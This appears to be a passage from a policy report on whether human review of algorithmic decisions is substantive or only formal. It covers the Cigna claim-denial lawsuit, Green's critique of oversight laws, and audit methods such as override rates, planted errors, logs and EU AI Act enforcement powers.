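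Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny claims. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they were the ones using the software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, holding that the plan did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

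This is a clear rejection of formal review, but it came early in the case, when the judge was deciding whether the patients had stated a plausible claim, not whether Cigna had done what they alleged. The judge also dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, and all the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) with Cigna proposed that they ask the court in October to let them represent other patients, with written arguments on that question running until March 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

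*Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, a briefing by the benefits consultancy NFP, mentions bills in several states on insurers' use of AI. It also cites a US Senate committee report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in refusals to cover care after a hospital stay.

### Why reviewers let results stand

*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, sorts the influences on clerks' oversight into four groups: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A vendor mainly controls the technology. The employer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, and a high enough caseload can rule out careful review on its own. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average.

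Targets make the problem worse, because speed is much easier to measure than accuracy. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. It also timed work that did involve reading. According to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for a decision on hospital discharge. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues saying that they couldn't do the job well in four minutes. In ProPublica's *A doctor at Cigna said her bosses pressured her* (2024), Day says that managers cared more about being fast than being right. Day was in dispute with Cigna, which had threatened to fire her, but the dashboards are separate evidence of the time targets.

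A wrong denial would lower a doctor's accuracy only if someone discovered it, usually through an appeal. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. A doctor who signed 1,000 wrong denials might hear about 50 of them, months later, but the scorecard arrived every month.

Disagreeing with software can also take more work than agreeing. In Poland, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the system recorded each changed profile and the clerk had to type a justification. Clerks who accepted a profile didn't have to explain anything. If typing a reason took three minutes, justifying five changes a day would take only 15 minutes, but a manager could also question each change later as the clerk's personal decision. Employers have a fair reason to ask for explanations, since a clerk might change profiles out of favouritism. They could reduce the imbalance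 by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the clerk agreed.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it, possibly because their skills had declined. At Cigna, a doctor who signed denials without opening files got no practice at judging whether a test was necessary. The recruiter who reads only the tool's top 20 applications may slowly forget what a good but unusual one looks like.

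Review work is often dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant was told that the university's exam rules required a human overseer, and had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

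They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, some insight into how the AI had reached a grade, a sense that they were contributing, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues used these wishes and research on job satisfaction to develop 12 considerations for designing review screens. A workshop with twelve people can't show how months of this work would affect anyone, but the study treats motivation as a condition of good oversight. Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Criterion 4 mentions motivation.

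Making review more interesting can make it less thorough, though. An overseer who concentrates on borderline cases would look at the applicants ranked around 20th, where the shortlist ends, and would miss the applicant with the foreign qualification, who ranked 212th.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers have been relying on human oversight that doesn't work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) starts from a survey of 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others stress that a person must keep discretion over the result, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement.

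Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages organizations to add a reviewer in name only. Reviewers who have discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, regularly depart from risk scores, but often by detaining people whom the tool recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that the reviewer can override the system, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. Green argues that people override badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

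The more general argument behind this is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

The second criticism is that the human's presence makes a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. If a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

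Reviewers do catch some errors, so the first criticism is too strong if it means that they catch none. The clinicians reading knee scans overruled the AI about two times in three when it was wrong, although they would have done better on those scans without it. The general argument also assumes that the reviewer and the software have the same information, but the recruiter can recognise a degree that the tool failed to read, without having to predict job performance better than the tool does.

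The second criticism is harder to answer because it would apply even to excellent reviewers. If an agency uses facial recognition in a way that violates people's rights, a careful officer who removes the false matches makes the practice more accurate and easier to defend. But if the only objection to a system is its errors, a reviewer who actually removes them makes the system somewhat more legitimate.

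Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which doesn't mean removing the human and letting the software decide. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and let the public review and approve the justification. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the human's role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm.

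| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, mostly or entirely, with the algorithm used only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely, with the algorithm used only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

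The most useful part of Green's proposal is that an agency wanting to combine people and software would also need evidence that the people could oversee the software and that decisions would improve. The AI Act already requires public authorities to describe how they will implement human oversight, but describing a clerk's powers is much easier than testing whether clerks catch wrong profiles. The Polish ministry would have struggled to meet Green's requirement, since it kept the scoring secret and its clerks changed almost none of the profiles.

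The proposal has limits too. It covers government agencies, so a private insurer like Cigna wouldn't have to change anything. A written justification can become a formality as easily as a signature, unless the person who approves it is willing to reject it. The evidence would come largely from experiments, which can't reproduce a year of boredom and pressure to meet targets. An agency could pass the test with fresh staff and then double their caseload.

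### Who gets the blame

When software and a person make a bad decision together, the person is easier to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green draws on Elish's work to argue that oversight policies move responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

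In one case, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to correct the system's mistakes. The officers failed here, since the match was plainly wrong, but someone senior had decided to give them such an unreliable tool.

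The person who signs a decision isn't always the one blamed for it. The Cigna patients received denial letters signed by individual doctors, but the defendants in the California case are the companies. That may be partly because companies can pay more. It also helped that ProPublica had obtained documents showing how the system worked, which a patient with only a signed letter would not have had.

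A vendor or agency can also use the presence of a human to reassure people before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The paper objects particularly to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, the phrase describes an actual loop, in which information goes from a sensor to a person and the person's instructions go back to the machine. Most decision systems have no such return path, and the phrase leaves unclear whether the person decides, can intervene, or is merely informed.

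Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of over 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the person. If that pattern holds, having a human in the loop may become less reassuring as AI improves.

Their paper is an argument about language and has no field data, so it can't show how common humanwashing is. But they offer a practical test, which is to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports that. A hiring vendor that advertises "every decision reviewed by a human" should be able to say how often the reviewers open a file. In Green's account, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". Both descriptions can be true of one system,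 but the service should then have been able to say how often its staff disagreed with the algorithm.

### What a required human still provides

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons to want human oversight: people can correct errors and bias, they can respond to circumstances with empathy, and someone must be answerable for the decision. A court can order a person or company to pay compensation, and that prospect may make them more careful, but neither is true of software.

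A review requirement that an organisation carries out badly can still give people something to enforce, though years later and only if they find out. In the Cigna case, patients could argue that pushing a button wasn't enough because their plans required a medical director to decide. If the plans had allowed software to decide, that argument would have failed even if nobody disputed the 1.2-second figure. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam benefited similarly because symbolic human involvement didn't meet the legal test.

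Corrêa and colleagues illustrate empathy with a student who keeps failing. A teacher who talks to the student may learn of an undiagnosed learning disability, or of younger siblings who need looking after, and offer more time or a different kind of test. A grading system applies the same standard to everyone. Making it more accurate would not fix this, because the grades may already be accurate and the relevant fact isn't in the exam. But the teacher helps only by talking to the student. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act supports these aims only partly.

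Defenders of oversight can also fairly say that a good system should produce few overrides, so the percentage alone doesn't show that the Polish clerks failed. This argument doesn't help much with Cigna, because 1.2 seconds was too short for a doctor to know whether a denial was correct, even if all 300,000 were.

Required review has changed results in some workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. Green, a critic of such policies, cites an evaluation which found that the staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. The county provides training and requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, so extra work doesn't always stop people from disagreeing with the score. The clinicians in Medicare's Texas approval queue also changed many results, though that was part of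 the queue's design.

The health insurer Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician. The doctor who signed the refusal had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. On a second appeal, a doctor at an outside company read the medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna paid seven months after the test.

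## How could a regulator tell substantive review from formal review?

An outside doctor had to read the medical record to find the mistake in Cigna's refusal, but a regulator can't reread every file. It needs evidence of how a company's reviewers generally work, preferably evidence that the company can't produce just by filling in forms. The best evidence would be how many wrong outputs the reviewers correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones, but ordinary records rarely contain either figure.

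### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer can do this only with *causal power* (the ability to change the output or its effects), *epistemic access* (enough knowledge to see what needs changing), *self-control* (the ability to choose an action and carry it out) and *fitting intentions* (wanting to reduce the risk). On their account, someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an employer is wrong to blame a reviewer who lacked one of these.

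An inspector can see whether a recruiter's account has permission to override a score, but that permission doesn't prove that the recruiter has causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that nobody in the workplace acts on. According to the EDPS, local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes that the software allowed. An inspector should therefore pick ten overrides from the log and find out whether those applicants got their interviews.

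To check epistemic access, the inspector needs to see the reviewer's screen as it was when they made the decision. The inspector could also give the recruiter a few files and ask which facts the tool had used. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but never its input. In the case of the applicant ranked 212th, a recruiter could interpret the score correctly and still not know that the parser had left the degree field blank.

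Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was reportedly watching a television show. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. Anyone who relied on that alert also lacked causal power, because it left no time to react. In an office, a regulator could check shift lengths, caseloads and whether reviewers catch fewer errors late in the day.

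Intentions are the hardest to observe, but a regulator can look at what the employer rewards. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A recruiter can face a similar conflict if the job includes both correcting unfairness and inviting only the candidates who look strongest. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, as the Act covers what people do rather than why they do it.

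All this evidence could show that a company has made good review possible. It wouldn't show that reviewers catch the errors.

### Checklists and performance tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can go through a list of features and procedures, or someone can test how well overseers perform.

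Their sample checklist covers whether the overseer has learned about over-reliance, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. Punzi and colleagues wrote a more detailed set of questions for recruitment tools, including whether more than one person oversees each case, whether the overseer can correct a parsing error by hand, and whether human corrections feed into later versions of the system. A vendor could use these questions to find a missing feature in an afternoon.

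Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them for other products. They can also reveal problems that a performance test would leave unexplained. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* for documenting who monitors what, who may intervene and how. When they applied it to a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A performance test might have shown only that both had missed the same errors.

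But a list can show that a recruiter attended a course on automation bias without showing whether the recruiter still defers to the score. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, since an auditor could always add another item on the reviewer's skills or maximum working hours. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

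In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how often they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs of the same screen. The results are much closer to what a regulator wants to know, but the tests require money and people who can run experiments. Testing 20 recruiters for one eight-hour day takes 160 hours of their time, or 1,920 hours a year if the vendor updates its model every month and repeats the test each time. A result from one employer may not apply to another with different staff, and nobody has settled how often to retest.

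Performance tests also need correct answers to compare the reviewer's decisions against. These can be established for a torn ligament, but it is difficult for fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Even with correct answers, someone has to decide how many errors a reviewer may miss, and Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test if the checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money but could miss the worst cases, because a company with a polished formal review would pass the checklist clearly and never be tested. It would be better to choose systems for testing by the harm they could do and the number of people they affect, and add a few at random.

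The Parliament Magazine piece, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight for every high-risk application. It argued that a system should not be used in its current form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases. This resembles Green's demand for evidence before public agencies adopt an algorithm, but it would cover private companies too. In the author's own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had the algorithm explained to them and used it for several rounds. Lawmakers did not include the trials in the Act.

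### The same override rate from opposite reviewers

The *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is easier to obtain than test results, but it can't replace them because a careful reviewer and one who changes decisions at random can have the same rate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and 500 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones. Another reviewer changes 4.9% of all decisions at random. The table gives the results, using averages for the random reviewer.

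| | No review | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 0 | 300 | 24.5 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | 190 | 465.5 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| Errors left | 500 | 390 | 941 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 4.9%, but the careful one removes 110 errors overall and the random one adds 441. A regulator that saw only the rate couldn't tell them apart. A minimum rate might even encourage random overrides, since changing one file in 20 takes much less effort than reading all 20.

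Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In this example there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so the careful reviewer would add more errors than they corrected if they overrode more than about 3.2% of the right decisions.

An improvement to the system could also make the careful reviewer harmful. Suppose the vendor updates it so that only 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. With the same habits, the reviewer now corrects 60 errors but introduces 198 new ones, leaving 238 errors instead of 100. A regulator therefore can't approve a review process once and assume it will keep working after an update.

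In these totals, every error counts the same. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If the 300 corrections reverse rejections of good applicants and the 190 mistakes only give weaker applicants an interview, the net figure of 110 understates the benefit of the review.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish detecting the system's errors from *synergy*, a more demanding goal in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The careful reviewer leaves fewer errors than the system's 500, but if people working without the system would have made only 350, the combination is still worse than leaving the work to them. A regulator therefore can't judge synergy without measuring how well people do the work unaided.

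### Finding out which decisions were wrong

An independent expert could tell the careful reviewer from the random one by rereading a sample of the files. Of 50 overrides by the careful reviewer, about 31 would turn out to be right, compared with two or three by the random reviewer. Rereading 50 files at three minutes each would take two and a half hours.

Finding errors that the reviewer missed takes longer. The careful reviewer left 9,510 decisions unchanged, and 200 of those are wrong. A sample of 500 would take 25 hours to read and contain roughly ten errors, compared with about 25 errors for the random reviewer. A regulator still has to check unchanged decisions, because a reviewer who approves everything leaves no overrides to examine.

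Checking decisions against later outcomes can take less work, but often only one kind of decision can be checked. An employer may learn that someone it hired was unsuitable, but it never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Lenders have the same problem with people they refuse. Cancer screening is easier to check, because a cancer found between two screenings may be one that the first screening missed. Appeals also help, but they cover only the patients who complain, and Cigna expected only 5% to do so.

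### Planting errors in real work

A company can also create cases whose right answer it already knows. For example, Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats, at unpredictable moments, into the X-ray images that security screeners examine. These pictures can both test and train screeners, and the software immediately tells them whether they found or missed each threat. The EDPS recommends such techniques because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare.

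A hiring tool could insert a fictional applicant with an excellent foreign degree and a mistakenly low score, then record whether the recruiter noticed the error. If recruiters caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. But an employer with 400 applications can't add 100 fictional ones, and adding four would reveal very little, because someone who usually catches half of errors and someone who catches nearly all of them could both catch three out of four.

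The vendor could pool results from 50 employers that each plant a few test cases. This would test the screen well but say little about any one employer, since a firm that gives its recruiter 15 seconds a file would barely change the average.

The test must also include cases that the system got right. Without them, a recruiter who overrides everything would catch every planted error and appear to review well, even though they would also overturn correct decisions.

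Companies could easily cheat if they ran the tests alone. A vendor might plant an obvious error, such as ranking a surgeon last for a surgical post. An employer might reduce caseloads during test week. Recruiters might learn to recognize the fictional applicants by their non-working phone numbers. An independent tester who chose the errors and the dates would prevent much of this. But the tester can plant only errors that someone has thought of. If nobody knew that the parser failed on foreign qualifications, the test might not include that error.

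If a tester lowers a real applicant's score and the recruiter doesn't notice, the applicant could lose out on a job because of the test. Testers can avoid this risk by using fictional applicants. If they use real applicants, the tool must restore the correct score before any decision takes effect.

### Logs as evidence

Most companies will find it easier to log reviewers' behaviour than to run tests. The AI Act's logging duties don't clearly require records of what the reviewer did, but a vendor can add them. The table lists some possible log entries, with an easy way to fake each one and a check that is harder to fake.

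| Entry | What it can reveal | How to game it | A harder check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a file | Decisions made too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leave the file open while doing something else | See whether long or difficult files take more time |
| Sources opened | Reviewers who look only at the score | Open each document and close it at once | Ask about a fact that appears only in the source |
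| Written reason | A reason that doesn't fit the case | Paste a stock phrase or have a language model write one | Have someone else compare the reason with the file |
| Override rate | Reviewers who almost never disagree | Change a few decisions at random | Reread samples of overrides and approvals |
| Second reviewer's verdict | Cases on which two people disagree | Let the second reviewer copy the first | Hide the first verdict until the second is final |

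Logs are much better evidence that a review was formal than that it was substantive. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, so they couldn't have read the files, but an average of four minutes would have shown only that they might have read them.

High agreement rates also need careful interpretation. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the officers were exercising independent judgement. That concern is valid, but both reviewers in the example above agreed with their system 95.1% of the time, so an auditor would have to look at the individual cases.

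Even an accurate log may leave out what the reviewer could see. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to show that the override happened but not which model version, confidence score or patient information the clinician saw. Another contributor, Royce Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct afterwards whether the decision was still reversible unless the system recorded it at the time. In a hypothetical hiring case, a log entry showing that a recruiter moved an applicant up at 14:05 is weak evidence of substantive review if the rejection email went out at 14:00. The thread has no data on how common such gaps are.

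For a sample of decisions, the tool could save a copy of the reviewer's screen, the model version, and whether the action could still be undone. An auditor could learn more from 100 such records than from 10,000 log entries marked only "reviewed", so the log doesn't necessarily need to be longer.

### The privacy cost of monitoring reviewers

A detailed record of how a recruiter works is also personal data about that recruiter. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), data protection law still applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's duties. An employer that tracked every mouse movement to prove that its recruiters were attentive would therefore have to justify the tracking under the GDPR.

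Monitoring can also make review worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may pay more attention, but that someone who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding if they doubt they can explain it well. The EDPS adds that reviewers can exercise their authority only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. If the hiring tool sends the recruiter's disagreements to a manager every week, the recruiter may start to agree with the tool more often.

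Employers can reduce these drawbacks by recording a sample of work instead of everything, deleting records on a fixed schedule, and keeping planted-error results out of pay and disciplinary decisions. They could also report results by team, but a team average can hide a reviewer who catches nothing. If nine reviewers each catch two-thirds of the errors and the tenth catches none, the team still catches 60%. Reporting the spread of individual results without names would reveal the gap. A regulator examining the employer's arrangements rarely needs to know who the tenth reviewer is, but an applicant disputing a rejection may need to know what a particular recruiter did.

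### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch #2/2025) is probably the fullest advice from a European public authority on checking oversight. It adopts a version of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control with agency, meaning the ability to override when appropriate. An auditor who used only that list might check the recruiter's authority but not their exhaustion, though the paper discusses workload and attention elsewhere.

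The EDPS wants regular external audits that cover people as well as software. Auditors should examine how far reviewers depend on the system's output, whether they should record a judgement before seeing it, whether the interface gives them enough time and information, and whether the workplace encourages them to challenge the system. Auditors asking these questions would have found many of the problems in the Polish job centres, where clerks had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the system.

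When a system makes too many decisions for people to review each one, the EDPS accepts sampling but warns that harm may occur before a reviewer sees the case. Errors affecting people outside the sample may never be corrected. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks on risky or low-confidence decisions. For the hiring tool, this could mean reading 40 random rejections and every file in which the parser left a field blank.

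The EDPS also suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer. Checking in sequence allows time for reflection, but separate decisions reduce the influence of the first judgement and give an auditor better evidence. For example, if each file has one right answer and two recruiters disagree on 30 of 200 files, at least 30 of their 400 verdicts are wrong.

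The paper draws on Laux's work to propose building distrust into the institution. Organisations would justify in writing their use of a system, rotate the people who supervise it, and publish the results of tests of human oversight. Publishing the results would be a big improvement on a vendor's claim that a person reviews every decision, because applicants and rival vendors could see which errors the reviewers had caught.

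The EDPS's advice doesn't set a minimum standard for effective oversight. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works and warns that without them, oversight risks becoming a procedural formality. The advice also isn't binding, so a private employer can ignore it without breaking any law.

The criteria in the European guidelines WP251 and in California's rules mostly concern the reviewer's authority, competence and information rather than performance. WP251's test of whether the reviewer actually influences the outcome comes closest to measuring performance, but a reviewer who decided at random would also have plenty of influence.

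### What authorities can demand now

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already require an employer to provide information and can audit how it processes personal data. In an inquiry like the Austrian one into Unsere Wasserkraft, an authority could ask a company with a nominal reviewer for time stamps, training records and a demonstration of the review screen. The authority would not need proof of the reviewer's catch rate, because Article 22 concerns whether the decision was solely automated, not whether the reviewer was good at the job.

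Authorities enforcing the AI Act will have more documents to work with once the high-risk rules apply. The European Union revised Article 11 in 2026, but it still requires a provider's technical documentation to demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can request information, inspect premises and use the other powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices products on sale.

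Under the 2024 wording of Article 77 of the *EU AI Act*, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation kept under the Act when they need it to do their work. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system. The 2026 amendment clarified how these bodies cooperate. But testing could show that the hiring tool ranks foreign graduates too low without showing whether recruiters notice.

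An authority's power to order a planted-error test with real reviewers is much less clear. The best argument for it is that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and documents that only list buttons don't show that oversight is effective. A vendor could answer that its duty is only to make oversight possible. Bauer reads the article similarly, as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. An authority would have a stronger case for requesting tests the vendor has already run, or for telling the vendor that its documentation doesn't support its claims. The planned European standard's clause on testing for automation bias could resolve much of this uncertainty.

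Vendors can run tests without waiting for an order. The amended Act lets providers of high-risk systems test them in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with a future customer, subject to safeguards. By August 2027, each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for developing and testing AI. In a sandbox, a vendor and an authority could agree on a trial in which recruiters review a list with known errors. Both routes are voluntary, so a vendor that expects a poor result can avoid them.

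In the United States, the FDA's suggestion of usability testing under Criterion 4 is voluntary too.

Bauer argues that until late 2027, only contracts will settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. An employer could require the vendor to plant errors every quarter, disclose the results, and refund part of the fee if recruiters working at an agreed pace catch fewer than half of them. Bauer stresses that such a promise matters only to the extent that a court will enforce it, and the contract would protect the employer but not the applicant ranked 212th, who has no right to see the results.
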